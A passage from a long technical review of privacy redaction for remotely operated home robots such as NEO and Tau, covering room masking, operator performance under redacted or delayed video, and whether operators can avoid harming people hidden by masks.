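A no-video rule has a similar weakness if the video stops only at the threshold, because the operator has already seen more and more of the room as the robot crossed the hall. The system has to stop the video or black out the doorway before the room comes into view.

Hubers and colleagues preferred to cover a doorway with a black mask rather than a painted-in replacement, which they thought might look like a second door and confuse the operator. A black mask makes it obvious that there is something beyond the doorway that the operator isn't allowed to see.

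In the researchers' second study, 30 people drove a robot through a flat and listed the cleaning supplies. For half of them, the researchers covered the bedroom doorway with a black sheet to imitate a perfect mask, hid toys and blurred family photographs. These drivers found an average of 5.33 of the six supplies, compared with 5.13 for the others, so there was no measurable loss. But all the supplies were in the kitchen and living room, so nobody needed to see into the bedroom. The result supports blocking rooms irrelevant to the job, but it is weak evidence about blocking rooms where the operator has work to do.

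### Mirrors, glass and a robot that is lost

A mirror in the hall opposite the bathroom door can show the bathroom to a camera that faces away from the bathroom. The pixel test places the reflection's pixels on the mirror's surface or, if the depth sensor misjudges the distance, somewhere behind it. Both positions are outside the zone, so the reflection stays visible. A mirror on the bathroom's far wall can also show the corners beside the door, but a mask over the doorway would cover that mirror. The owner could mark hall mirrors on the map so that the software covers them too, but would have to remember to include mirrored wardrobe doors.

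Glass is a problem because a depth sensor may measure the surface behind it or return no reading. Amazon lists floor-to-ceiling windows, mirrors and highly reflective objects among the things that can make Astro get stuck or have trouble navigating. The surfaces that make the pixel test fail may therefore also make the robot's estimate of its position less accurate, and the test depends on that estimate.

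A wider mask can compensate for small errors in position and heading. With the robot 1.5 metres from the door, a sideways error of 10 centimetres would leave 10 centimetres of the doorway uncovered, and the operator would see a 30-centimetre-wide strip of the far wall through the gap. A heading error of 2 degrees could add another 5 centimetres at the door. Extending the mask by 20 centimetres on each side would cover both errors, and the operator would lose sight of only the door frame and some of the hall wall.

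Moving the robot can cause larger errors. Samsung's *How can I set a No-go zone on my Jet Bot?* warns that the vacuum may clean the no-go zones if it doesn't start from its station or if the owner has moved the station. A Roborock vacuum manual, *Instructions for use* (on ManualsLib), warns that moving the robot by hand or changing the home significantly may erase the zones. It also tells owners not to use the zones to isolate hazards, which suggests that they can't guarantee privacy either.

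Tau's staff carry a robot into somebody's home for each visit, so the robot would have to be located on the right map before a map-based zone could work. NEO stays in one home, but it sometimes falls over, according to Fortune, and a resident who helps it up may leave it facing another way. When the robot's position is uncertain, the safest response is to stop the video until it has located itself again. The operator would then have no picture at a time when the robot might need help, perhaps at the top of the stairs.

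### Recognising a room by its appearance

Software can instead identify the room from the picture itself. In *PlaceAvoider*, Templeman, Korayem and colleagues (2014) developed this method for wearable cameras that take a photograph every few seconds. They pointed out that even a perfect indoor positioning service reports only where the camera is, which doesn't help when a camera in a hallway points into a bathroom.

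The owner first photographs each room, which took between 37 and 147 pictures per room in tests. The software compares each new picture with these in two ways. It counts distinctive points, such as the corners of a particular object, that match one room much better than the others. It also compares overall colour and texture, which helps with blurred pictures and bare walls. Finally, it uses the order of the pictures, since someone who was in the kitchen three seconds ago is probably still there.

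Four of the researchers tested the software in three homes and two workplaces, with five rooms in each, by wearing a phone on a cord around the neck. From single pictures, each kind of comparison alone identified the room about 64% of the time. Combining the two and using the whole sequence raised this to 89.8%. Accuracy fell to 82.6% without later pictures, which aren't available in live video. These averages count all errors, including mistaking one harmless room for another, so they don't show what share of bathroom pictures the software recognized. Accuracy was lowest in a sparsely furnished house, at 74.6% even with the whole sequence.

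Some of the errors came from pictures taken through doors or windows, where little of the room was visible. Using the order of the pictures probably makes such errors more likely. With five rooms, the software assumes a 96% chance of staying in the same room between pictures and a 1% chance of moving to any particular other one. It will therefore label a single bathroom picture between two hall pictures correctly only if that picture fits the bathroom about (0.96 / 0.01)², or 9,200, times better than it fits the hall. A sharp picture with distinctive details might do that, but one showing only a strip of white tile probably wouldn't. Video would reduce the problem because even a quick look into a room lasts several frames.

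Learned image features have since largely replaced the hand-designed ones that PlaceAvoider used, and a robot no longer needs photographs of a particular bathroom. An open-vocabulary detector can search for large, common objects such as a toilet, bathtub or bed. That could protect a bathroom on a first visit, before the robot has a map. It would fail when only tiles and a towel rail are visible through the door, and in a studio flat it might black out the whole home because of the bed. Appearance works better as a second check alongside the map. If the software covers the picture whenever either one indicates a private room, a robot that loses its position on the map doesn't automatically expose the bathroom, but false alarms from both methods add up.

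### Hours, closed doors and towels

Residents can also limit when an operator connects. Ynetnews reports that NEO's owners will be able to use an app to set the hours when operators may take control. An owner could choose late morning, when everybody is normally dressed or out. But a flatmate who comes home ill doesn't know about the schedule, and lights or messages on the robot that show when somebody is watching don't help someone in the shower. With Tau, an adult has to stay for the whole visit, so it can't be scheduled for when the home is empty.

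A closed door is the simplest control and in several ways the best. It works even when the robot has lost track of its location, blocks the view of both the head and wrist cameras, and keeps the room out of the stored video. Guests understand it without an app. However, some of these robots can open doors, and Ynetnews lists opening doors among the basic tasks that NEO is meant to do by itself. Either the software must therefore treat a closed door as a boundary, or the resident must lock it.

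Closing doors and excluding zones does not protect people who undress elsewhere. A resident might cross the hall in a towel, a guest might change beside the sofa bed, or a parent might change a baby on the living-room floor. A studio flat may have no separate bedroom to exclude. These cases need either the body masks described earlier, which miss some frames, or a way to stop the video immediately.

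The owner may also be the operator, since 1X advertises that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere with a phone and a headset. In a shared flat, a woman could therefore want to keep the same flatmate who draws the zones out of her bedroom. Ring explains that an out of bounds zone on Astro stops any user from driving the robot in, but the camera can still see into it. A rule that protected everyone in the home would apply to the owner too and would let each person close their own room.

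### What an excluded room costs

The most obvious drawback is that the room doesn't get cleaned. Bathroom cleaning is a large part of what these services sell. KTVU found that Tau advertises one of its robots, Chelsea, as particularly good at kitchens and bathrooms, and Fortune names cleaning the bathroom as a job for which NEO needs a remote employee. Under either account of NEO's zones, a closed-off bathroom therefore stays dirty for now, because NEO can't yet clean it without an operator. The difference between the accounts will matter if NEO learns to do the job by itself, because a rule that bars only operators would then let it clean the bathroom without a stranger watching.

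That might not keep all the data at home. SMARTmania reports that NEO sometimes sends part of its sensor data to 1X's servers while working autonomously. The company says it does not store the data there.

Closing off rooms is a more serious problem if someone falls in the bathroom. A robot under a strict no-entry rule can't bring her a phone, and under a no-view rule the operator can't see her from the hall. On a Tau visit, the operator couldn't hear her call out either, because the microphones are off. This matters most for the people who would benefit most from a robot at home, such as those who are frail or live alone.

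### Strict blocking or an exception

The argument for strict blocking is that any exception can be abused. An operator who wants to look could claim to have heard a crash, and an intruder who takes over an account could approve his own request. Residents asked at every visit may start approving requests without checking who is in the room. The owner's approval also doesn't cover a guest in the shower. A rule without exceptions is also easier to test, and everyone in the home can understand it.

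However, a rule that can't be lifted may protect people less in practice than one that can. A household that wants the bath scrubbed would have to leave the bathroom out of the restricted zone permanently, which exposes it in every session. Most people in Butler and colleagues' second survey were also open to conditional exceptions. Tau's opt-in at booking is a crude exception because it applies to the room rather than to a particular moment, and the customer gives permission before anyone knows who will be in the bathroom when the robot arrives.

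A narrower exception seems better for cleaning. By default, the robot couldn't enter the room and the operator couldn't see into it. When the robot was ready, a resident would check that the bathroom was empty, put away her medicines and open it for 20 minutes, after which it would close automatically. The resident gives up little privacy because nobody needs to be in the room during the cleaning. Only someone in the home should be able to approve access, through a control that the operator can't reach.

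A fall is harder to handle because the person in the room may be unable to answer. Residents could agree beforehand to let the robot enter without an operator or a video feed, look for someone on the floor, and phone a relative or the emergency services. The robot might mistake a pile of towels for a person, or miss someone who has fallen. A mistaken call would still expose much less than opening the camera to a stranger. Whether an operator should ever see the video in an emergency can be decided separately.

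## What redaction costs the operator in speed and success

In rooms that residents leave open, the operator has to work from the redacted video. Three small experiments, with tasks easier than most housework, measured how much a redacted view slows people down or makes them fail. All three found little or no loss, and a company could cite them to argue that it can protect residents with almost no effect on the operator's work. But newer research on robot arms and headsets suggests that redaction can greatly reduce speed or success if it delays the video or removes detail near the gripper.

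### Three objects in four minutes

Butler and colleagues asked 18 people to operate a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, from a computer in the same room. A barrier hid the robot, and noise in their headphones covered the sound of its motors. Operators clicked on the gripper in a 3D picture of the robot, then moved the gripper with three arrows and turned it with three wheels. They had four minutes to pick up three objects from a table and put them in a box. One object had an awkward shape, such as a brush with a handle, and another was partly transparent, such as a water bottle.

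Each person did the task three times, with new objects and a different view each time. The clear view combined an ordinary camera picture with a point cloud, a 3D image whose dots mark where a depth sensor detected a surface. In the obscured view, colour-skewed superpixels covered the camera picture, and anything closer to the sensor than a set distance was black. The point cloud lost its colour and every dot that did not belong to an object on the table. The third view showed only a plain box for each object. A different group of three people followed each of the six possible orders of the views, so practice did not favour any one view.

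The number of objects people boxed did not differ significantly between the clear and obscured views (p = 0.72), but people rated the obscured view 0.67 points lower for ease of use. The boxes-only view was difficult at first, but the gap narrowed with practice. Butler and colleagues were surprised by how much practice helped, though they note that people may also have been learning what kinds of object to expect.

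The point cloud probably explains part of the obscured view's success, because an operator who could not find the edge of a brush in the superpixels could still see its shape in the cloud. The result therefore supports coarsening colour while keeping depth sharp, but it is weak evidence of how well people would manage with a superpixel picture alone. The score was also crude. Someone who boxed the third object after three minutes scored the same as someone who did so in the last second, so the obscured view could have slowed people down without lowering their scores.

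### Beach balls among cardboard boxes

In an experiment in Mount Vernon, Iowa, 21 people with an average age of 40 drove a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, around cardboard boxes in a space of about 3 by 5 metres. They had to find two beach balls, bump into each one and return to the start. Everyone drove four times, once each with a plain greyscale picture, a depth image, an edge drawing, and a combination of the depth image and edge drawing that removed most of the drawing's surface texture.

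Drivers completed the course 85.5% of the time, and those using the filters averaged 1.3 collisions per drive. Neither the success rate nor the collision rate differed significantly between views. The average time was 198 seconds with the plain picture and longer with every filter, but only the combined view was significantly slower, at 238 seconds. That difference (p = 0.023) would not be significant after a common correction for testing three filters, which lowers the cut-off from 0.05 to about 0.017.

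The slowdown, if real, is 20%. An hour's cleaning would take 72 minutes, or the operator would leave a sixth of the work undone after an hour. But inexperience slowed the drivers about as much as the slowest filter did. They averaged 252 seconds on their first drive and 214 on their second, regardless of which views they had.

The course also contained five books, which stood in for private papers. With the plain picture, drivers noticed an average of 3.29 books and could identify 1.10, for example by reading the title. With the depth image, which hid the books best, they noticed 2.38 fewer and could identify almost none. This protects privacy, and the drivers were not significantly slower, but an operator who is mopping needs to notice a book on the floor because it is an obstacle.

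### Cleaning supplies in a flat

Hubers and colleagues' second study used the setting closest to a real home. Thirty people drove a robot through a flat and listed the cleaning supplies, using a games console joystick and a floor plan. Fifteen saw the flat as it was. For the other 15, the researchers hid signs of children by removing a pushchair and toys, hanging a sheet over the bedroom doorway and replacing family photographs with blurred copies.

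The hiding made no measurable difference to how many of the six supplies people found, and the two groups named the brands and locations about equally well. On a scale of 1 to 5, people's agreement that children regularly visited averaged 2.13 in the altered flat and 3.86 in the unaltered one. The true effect may have been larger, because two people in the unaltered flat apparently clicked the wrong answer. They disagreed with the statement but gave the pushchair and toys as their reasons.

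However, Hubers and colleagues hid nothing that the task required. A filter that removed text would have been a harder test, since people were asked to report brand names and five of the six supplies had them. Even with a clear view, some people could not read the label on the washing-up liquid and took it for bleach, a mistake that could do real damage if an operator made it while cleaning.

Hubers and colleagues also altered the flat by hand so that faults in masking software could not affect the results, and kept network delay low by putting the robot and the driver's computer on the same local network. The study therefore measures how perfect, instant redaction affects the driver's performance. Real software would sometimes cover the wrong thing and always take some time.

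### How large a loss the experiments could miss

A p-value of 0.72 means that if the two views were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 72% of the time. It is not the probability that the views are equally good. A small sample often gives a high p-value even when there is a real difference.

The usual standard is that a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. When n people each try both views, the smallest average difference that meets this standard is roughly

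2.8 / √n

standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the gap between the two views varies from person to person. The 2.8 comes from adding 1.96, for a 5% significance test, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. When two separate groups of n people each see one view, the figure is about 2.8 × √(2/n), and the standard deviation is that of people's scores. Small samples need slightly larger differences than these formulas give, and the table allows for that.

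| Experiment | Design | Smallest difference it would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing objects | 18 people, each using every view | 0.7 standard deviations |
| Driving to beach balls | 21 people, each using every view | 0.6 standard deviations |
| Listing cleaning supplies | Two groups of 15 | 1.1 standard deviations |

The combined view slowed driving by 40 seconds, which the researchers reported as 0.656 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 61 seconds. The smallest slowdown the experiment could reliably detect was therefore about 39 seconds, or 20%. It would probably have missed a 10% slowdown, which could still matter to a service that charges by the visit. Reliably detecting a 10% slowdown would take about 75 people.

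Collisions are even harder to compare because they are rare and vary a lot by chance. If they occurred independently at an average of 1.3 per drive, the experiment would reliably detect only an increase of at least about one collision per drive, or nearly 80%. It could miss a filter that caused a third more collisions.

For the boxing task, the p-value and sample size imply that the obscured view could have been worse by up to 0.4 or 0.6 standard deviations, depending on which view was slightly ahead in the sample. If the standard deviation was one object, the loss could be about half an object out of three. The experiment therefore makes a very large loss unlikely but does not rule out one that a household would notice.

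The tasks were also forgiving. The driver of a slow robot on wheels can stop whenever the picture is unclear. Boxing three objects in four minutes allows 80 seconds per object. Butler and colleagues did not study how often a filter led people to disturb other things. Nobody had to carry a full glass, strip a bed or wipe around a vase. On a real visit, Tau's robot knocked things over even though its operator had an unredacted view. The difference between views would probably be larger on harder tasks.

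### Point clouds and headsets

The operators of NEO and Tau's robots wear headsets, which none of these three experiments used. *A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation* (Dincer, Zaremski and colleagues, 2026) compared four headset views. The 31 participants, aged 20 to 33, guided one robot arm by hand while a second arm copied it. They nested plastic cups between boxes of cereal and sugar, stacked T-shaped blocks, and placed a wire loop over a stand.

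Operators were slowest and failed most often with four ordinary colour videos floating in front of them. They did better with a coloured point cloud, and best with the cloud plus a colour close-up from the robot's wrist. They also did worse with stereo video, which shows each eye the picture from a different lens, than with either point-cloud view.

The point cloud showed much less of the room than the videos did. Software removed everything outside a tight box around the tabletop and the objects for the task, then removed the table as well. The operator saw about 75,000 dots, updated ten times a second. So a view for tabletop work can hide the rest of the room and still help the operator, as long as it shows depth well.

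A home robot could not easily reproduce this view. The cloud came from three fixed cameras around the table, and a cloud made only from cameras on a robot's head and wrists would have gaps behind every object. The cloud also appeared right where people's own hands were moving the first arm, which Dincer and colleagues think explains some of its advantage. The wrist camera gave the best results, but it would also give an operator the closest view of a letter on the counter.

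Results from smaller studies are mixed. *GHOST in the Robots* (2026) tested experts who used a headset to control two robots at once. They completed the task in 26 of 27 expert-task pairings with a 3D scene built from the robots' own cameras, and in 22 with colour video alone. In *Vision in Action* (2025), eight people took slightly longer with a point cloud than with video for each eye, but they reported less motion sickness with the cloud, and six preferred it.

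Dincer and colleagues' point cloud kept its colour, so their result does not show that an operator could work from depth alone. Only the obscured view in the boxing task combined a colourless cloud with a degraded camera picture. An obvious next test is to give operators a colourless cloud of the room with a small window of clear colour around the gripper.

### When the picture gets worse

Poor network connections also remove detail from the video, so research on them offers more evidence. In *TAMS* (2026), people grasped objects remotely through several camera views over a wireless link with reduced capacity. The table compares three ways of dividing that capacity among the views.

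| Division of capacity | Time, good link | Time, worst link | Success, worst link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24.7 s | 68.9 s | 48% |
| Fixed and unequal | 23.4 s | 52.1 s | 60% |
| Adjusted to the task | 23.5 s | 43.9 s | 71% |

On the good link, success was between 90% and 92% with all three. On the worst link, success fell much less when the most useful view stayed sharp. A whole-image filter resembles the equal division because it leaves as much detail in the far wall as in the cup. A filter that left the area around the gripper clear would probably hinder the operator less, but it would also expose any private things beside the cup. The exact percentages don't transfer to filters, because a failing link can disturb video in ways that a steady blur does not.

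Operators can also have much more trouble with a task while succeeding almost as often. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians and eight engineering students used a robot and a video feed to steer a wire through a model of blood vessels, making 480 attempts under 15 network conditions. When the network lost 5% of its data packets, operators reached the target in 28 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 on a good connection. But average wrong turns per attempt rose from 0.56 to 1.19, and all eight clinicians rated the connection with packet loss unacceptable for the task.

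Reducing the network's capacity from 40 to 30 megabits a second had a similar effect. Median confidence fell from 6 to 3 on a 7-point scale, and wrong turns rose from 0.44 to 0.94 per attempt. Success fell clearly only in the worst condition, which combined more delay, more lost data and less capacity. In that condition, success was 78.1% and operators made 1.91 wrong turns per attempt.

These operators could pull the wire back out of the wrong vessel and try again, so a mistake usually only slowed them down. Being able to retry may also explain why people in the boxing task boxed about as many objects with the obscured view, even though they found it harder. But an operator who knocks a glass off a counter can't undo it. A trial of redaction in homes should therefore count spills, drops and second attempts as well as finished chores.

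### Delay and frame rate

Redaction can also slow the operator by making the picture late, which delays every correction of the robot's hand. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, which draws on more than 200,000 hours of recorded robot work, adds up the delays between a command and the picture of its result:

total delay = command link + processing + slowest body part needed + video

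Redaction on the robot adds delay. The team tested the effect of delay by asking people to move a simulated robot hand to a target position and angle. With no added delay, they took about 13 seconds to reach a target 2 centimetres in size. Adding 200 milliseconds doubled the time to 26 seconds, and adding 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62 seconds. Operators overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and then moved back. They hardly noticed a total delay below about 100 milliseconds, and reducing it further gained little. The team ran only ten trials for each condition, so the trend is more reliable than the exact times.

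Other tasks tolerate more delay. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues delayed both the commands and the video by 300 milliseconds, and their operators still succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts to steer a wire through vessels. However, a robot hand reaching for the handle of a cup has nothing to guide it the way vessel walls guide a wire.

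Some tasks are more sensitive to delay. *Effects of variation in system responsiveness on user performance in virtual environments* (2025) cites earlier work in which a delay of only 50 milliseconds harmed performance. That work also found that raising the frame rate stopped helping at about ten frames per second.

Video below about 5 frames a second is too jerky for many tasks. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) cites a study in which operators could manage with low resolution and little colour, but their performance became much worse and less consistent below 5 frames a second. It also cites research in which players of a shooting game did up to seven times worse at 4 frames a second than at 30.

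Researchers planning for robots on the Moon found a similar limit. In *Investigation of minimum frame rate for low-latency planetary surface teleoperations* (2017), volunteers drove a rover to find target objects using only its two cameras, while the researchers varied the frame rate. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that a preliminary experiment found a threshold of 4 to 6 frames a second. Searching from a rover is slow work, so an operator catching a tipping glass would probably need a higher rate.

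These findings favour simple, fast filters. If an operator copes better with a coarse picture than with a late or jerky one, a plain blur may hinder him less than a selective mask that leaves most of the picture sharp but takes a fifth of a second to compute.

### The delay that masking adds

The next table lists processing times for redaction alongside the Maniformer team's results. Most of the times come from software described earlier. The 11 milliseconds for outlining people comes from *Low-Latency Video Anonymization for Crowd Anomaly Detection* (2024), whose method hides whole bodies.

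| Redaction step | Delay added | Estimated time to reach a 2 cm target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 13 s |
| Outlining people | 11 ms | 14 s |
| Finding faces, one camera | 21 ms | 14 s |
| Finding faces, three cameras in turn | 63 ms | 17 s |
| Checking for laptops, medication and people | 207 ms | 26 s |
| Holding back 10 frames to catch late detections | 333 ms | 34 s |
| Labelling a room from depth and coarse colour | 370 ms | 36 s |

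The last column is based on the assumption that time rises in a straight line between the delays the team tested. It probably overstates the effect of the shortest delays, since people hardly notice them. A real robot would also start with more delay than the simulation, which had only about 33 milliseconds before the team added any. Still, the differences between the rows are large. Covering faces or bodies with fast software should have little effect on an operator's performance, but checking for several kinds of object or waiting for later frames could double the time needed for a precise movement.

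Slow software also lowers the frame rate. If Choi and colleagues' method checked for three kinds of object and finished each frame before starting the next, a new frame would arrive every 207 milliseconds. Each frame would stay on the display until the next one arrived, so the operator would see images between 207 and 414 milliseconds old, not counting network delay. On an ordinary processor, the method takes 159 milliseconds per frame for a single kind of object, or about six frames a second.

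A high frame rate does not guarantee a short delay, however. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) describes software that counts fruit in video on a small Nvidia computer. The software handles more than 30 frames a second, even though each frame takes longer than a thirtieth of a second to process, because the computer works on several frames at once. A robot company could therefore truthfully advertise masked video at 30 frames a second while the masking added a tenth of a second of delay, so buyers need to know both the frame rate and the delay.

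Engineers can sometimes remove much of the delay without changing the mask. *Selecting Person Segmentation Models for Real-Time Video Call Backgrounds on the CPU* (2026) reports that the same network for outlining people took 33 milliseconds per frame in one software library and 4.4 in another. Refining the outline can take longer than finding the person. In another program in the same comparison, smoothing the mask over time and tidying its edges cut the speed from almost 90 frames a second to about 34. A privacy mask can have rough edges, so a robot could enlarge it slightly and skip the tidying.

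A robot could also send each frame immediately, using the mask from the last frame it had finished checking. This nearly eliminates the delay, but the mask is slightly out of date. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second moves 8 centimetres in 69 milliseconds and 25 centimetres in 207, so the mask would need a margin at least that wide. A person who has just come through the door has no earlier mask, and would be visible until the software finished checking the first frame that showed them.

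### Practice, discomfort and training data

The people in the three redaction experiments were beginners, and professional operators may cope better. The Maniformer team followed six people who collected robot data using ordinary screens. Over five to seven weeks, their rates rose from 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030. Beginners tended to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators moved several at once.

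Operators might learn to work with a filter, as people began to do with the boxes-only view. But practice can't restore information that the filter has removed. An experienced operator may learn to judge a cup's position from a depth image but still won't be able to see whether the cup is clean. An experiment would have to train people for weeks with each view to find out how much of the initial loss in speed and success remains.

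Long sessions are another gap in the evidence. In the Maniformer team's tests, people using a headset lasted an average of 19 minutes before they felt discomfort, compared with 62 minutes for those using a flat screen. A cleaning visit lasts about an hour. The team tested only nine sessions per device and left out the two shortest headset sessions, of 3 and 8 minutes, so the true headset average may be lower. Redaction could worsen the discomfort if it makes the picture lag behind the operator's head movements. The point cloud in *Vision in Action* may have caused less sickness because a headset can redraw a cloud as soon as the wearer's head turns, without waiting for the robot's camera to turn.

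A poor view can also slow robots that are later trained on the operator's work. In the Maniformer experiments, robots trained on demonstrations that included unnecessary detours kept about 90% of the extra distance. When 80% of the demonstrations contained detours, the trained robot took 29% longer. An operator who hesitates or feels his way around a blurred object makes similar movements, and a robot trained on them would probably learn some of the same habits, even if it later worked from unredacted video.

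## Whether an operator can avoid harming people who are hidden

A household might accept slower cleaning in exchange for privacy, but not a greater risk of injury. There is a reasonable argument that it doesn't have to:

1. To avoid harming someone, an operator has to know where the person is, how they are moving and what they can reach.
2. The operator does not have to know who the person is.
3. A filter can keep position, movement and reach visible while hiding identity.

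If all of this is true, redaction need not make a robot less safe.

Some research suggests that removing visual detail need not make a robot perform worse. The operators in Dincer and colleagues' study worked better from a cloud of dots than from colour video, although the dots kept their colour. In Xu and Ayday's simulations, a robot reached its destination every time with each of three kinds of map. An attacker's first guess at which home a map showed was right 97% of the time with the most revealing kind, and 53% of the time even with the least revealing.

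But the argument covers only collisions between a robot and a person. In a home, a remote operator can do harm in other ways, and a mask can hide more than a person's identity.

### Five cases

Suppose a toddler is sitting on the kitchen floor. The operator needs to know that this is a child, because a toddler won't step aside and may grab the robot's leg, but he doesn't need to know whose child it is. A silhouette at the child's true size shows him enough. A coarse picture may not, because at 3 metres, a child who is 50 centimetres tall when seated is less than 3 pixels high in a 32 by 32 pixel view. A mask over the child's hands hides whether she has picked up the bottle of cleaner that the operator just put down.

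If an adult has collapsed, a mask shows the operator where not to move the robot, but it hides the skin colour, open eyes and shallow breathing that would help the operator tell whether someone lying still on the sofa is asleep or unconscious. English hospitals that watch patients by camera face the same problem. According to Oxford Health's leaflet for mental-health patients, *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*, staff see a blurred picture when they respond to an alert but a clear one when they measure pulse and breathing.

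At close range, a mask can hide a person's exact position too. Suppose a resident reaches for a mug that the robot is holding. A body mask covers her hand, and if the designers enlarged the mask by 3 centimetres to allow for errors, it may also cover the mug's handle and the robot's fingertips. The operator can tell that a hand is near the gripper but not whether a finger is inside it.

Suppose an operator is about to throw away a pile of papers, and the resident shakes his head. A silhouette hardly changes when a head turns from side to side. A face blur may show the movement, but at two shakes a second, a view with 5 frames a second shows each shake in only two or three frames. On a Tau visit, the operator couldn't hear him say no either. Throwing away the resident's papers against his wishes would harm him even without a collision, and to avoid that harm the operator has to know what he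 wants.

In the last case, the mask covers an object instead of a person. A detector mistakes a hot pan for a face, or treats a knife as part of the person who has just put it down, and the operator moves the robot's arm through the covered area. 1X has reduced this danger. Its chief executive says NEO can't pick up hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, and SMARTmania reports that cooking is blocked at first. But an arm reaching for a sponge can still knock a pan off the hob.

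The trouble in these cases comes mostly from losing sight of hands, expressions, signs of illness and nearby objects, rather than from not knowing who someone is. The argument works well for steering around an adult standing in the open, but less well the closer the robot works to people.

### Silhouettes and painted-out people

The choice of cover makes a large difference to what the operator can still see:

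| Cover | Is someone there? | Standing or lying? | Where are the fingers? | Shaking their head? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face blur | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Loose mask over the body | Yes | Roughly | No | No |
| Silhouette | Yes | Usually | Only when clear of the body | Hardly |
| Stick figure | Yes | Yes | Only if it includes finger joints | Only if it shows which way the head points |
| Painting the person out | No | No | No | No |

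Painting a person out is the most dangerous choice because the operator sees a clear floor where somebody is standing. A black shape at least gives the operator a reason to slow down or ask. In Hubers and colleagues' bookshelf clip, viewers of a version with two of the four books painted out reported significantly fewer books than viewers of the unaltered clip. The researchers concluded that this filter may not give remote users enough awareness of the scene. They tested it on books, but an operator has no better way of noticing a missing person.

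Painting a person out of the video also removes a layer of protection. Suppose the robot's own software fails to stop in one dangerous approach out of 100, and an operator who can see a silhouette fails to react in one out of 20. If these failures are independent, both happen in one dangerous approach out of 2,000. If the person is painted out, the operator can't react, and the robot fails to stop in one out of 100.

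Software has to find a person before it can paint her out of the video, so the robot could use her location to stop by itself. But the software could find her in the picture and still misjudge her distance, or the robot could lose its balance. The operator would also see the robot halt in front of what looks like empty floor, and might keep trying to drive across it.

A silhouette drawn over the real picture fails more safely than a view made up entirely of boxes or labels. If the detector misses someone, the silhouette view shows that person unredacted, so they lose privacy but the operator can still avoid them. In the other view, the person may vanish. A stick figure shows posture better than a silhouette does, such as when someone bends towards the camera, but software can misplace a joint that is out of sight. Drawing the stick figure on top of the silhouette would let the operator check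 one against the other.

### Leaving collisions to the robot

The main solution proposed for these difficulties is to have the robot prevent collisions itself. Redaction changes only what the operator sees, so software on the robot can still find people in the original video and slow or block any movement that would bring the robot too close to them.

It can also react faster than an operator. If a robot and a person are walking towards each other, the distance they need is

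d = (r + p) × t + r² / (2a) + p × r / a

where r is the robot's speed, p the person's speed, t the time before the robot starts to brake and a its deceleration. The first term is the distance they close before braking starts, and the other two are how far the robot and the person move while it brakes. Take NEO's walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, a person walking at 1.2, and an assumed deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Software that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs about 1.9 metres. An operator who takes 0.7 seconds, including the delay in the video, needs more than 3 metres, which is longer than many kitchens. If the robot slows to 0.3 metres a second near people, the software needs only half a metre.

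Limits on force matter when contact is unavoidable, as when the robot hands someone a mug. 1X's *NEO's Hands* gives the wrist's torque as 17.75 newton-metres. At 15 centimetres from the wrist, that torque can produce a push of about 118 newtons, roughly the weight of 12 kilograms, so software has to keep the hand well below full strength near people. According to The Next Web (2026), the hand has pressure sensors in its skin and joints that give way when pushed. 1X calls NEO's surface "entirely pinch proof" because a covering keeps fingers out of the joints, but the robot's own fingers could still close on someone's hand. Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist, told CBS News in 2026 that a humanoid could pinch a person who tried to pick it up.

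A robot with legs is harder to stop safely than one with wheels, because a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that such a robot could crush a person. Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). NEO weighs only 30 kilograms, but it is 168 centimetres tall and could fall on anyone in a circle of almost 9 square metres, the area of a small bedroom. SMARTmania reports that it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher in an early press trial, with a person steering it.

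Goldberg adds that a fallen humanoid may thrash about and hit people nearby as it tries to get up. He would not want one anywhere near a child or a baby. Making one of Tau's robots lie down in an emergency is safe only if the floor is clear. An operator with a redacted view might choose a spot where a toddler is sitting, so the robot should check the unredacted video before it lies down.

Companies are developing software for these jobs. Mint describes a safety system from the chip designer Nvidia that interprets sensor data about hazards and stops the robot when conditions aren't safe. Fort Robotics, in Philadelphia, makes controllers that give a robot a person's position and pose. The German company Neura Robotics says that its humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday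 Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity. When strangers operate a robot over a network, cybersecurity also affects physical safety, because an intruder who could change the force limits could hurt someone.

### What the robot's software leaves to the operator

Collision software can keep a robot arm from hitting a resident without detecting that she is frightened. It also would not stop an operator from handing a child a bottle of bleach. Someone has to judge whether a person is in distress, whether an object is safe for the person receiving it, and whether a resident has refused.

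Software could pass some of this on without showing the resident's face. 1X says that NEO understands and responds to gestures and expressions. A robot that recognised a shaken head could put the word "no" on the operator's display, or pause until the resident confirmed what she wanted. But if the software classified a grimace as a smile, the operator couldn't notice the mistake. The software might also mistake a child for an adult, and in Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, a product-liability lawyer recommends warning buyers that a humanoid may not reliably tell the two apart. A spoken "stop" that works for everyone would be more dependable than reading faces. The Gadgeteer reports that Tau already lets anyone present stop a visit, so a guest doesn't have to prove who she is.

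A robot can easily detect some faults, such as a camera that stops sending pictures, and can then slow down, put down what it is holding and wait. Failing to detect a person is worse because the robot carries on as usual, with no sign of an error. The operator is then the only protection left, and he may have stopped watching closely because the robot normally avoids people by itself.

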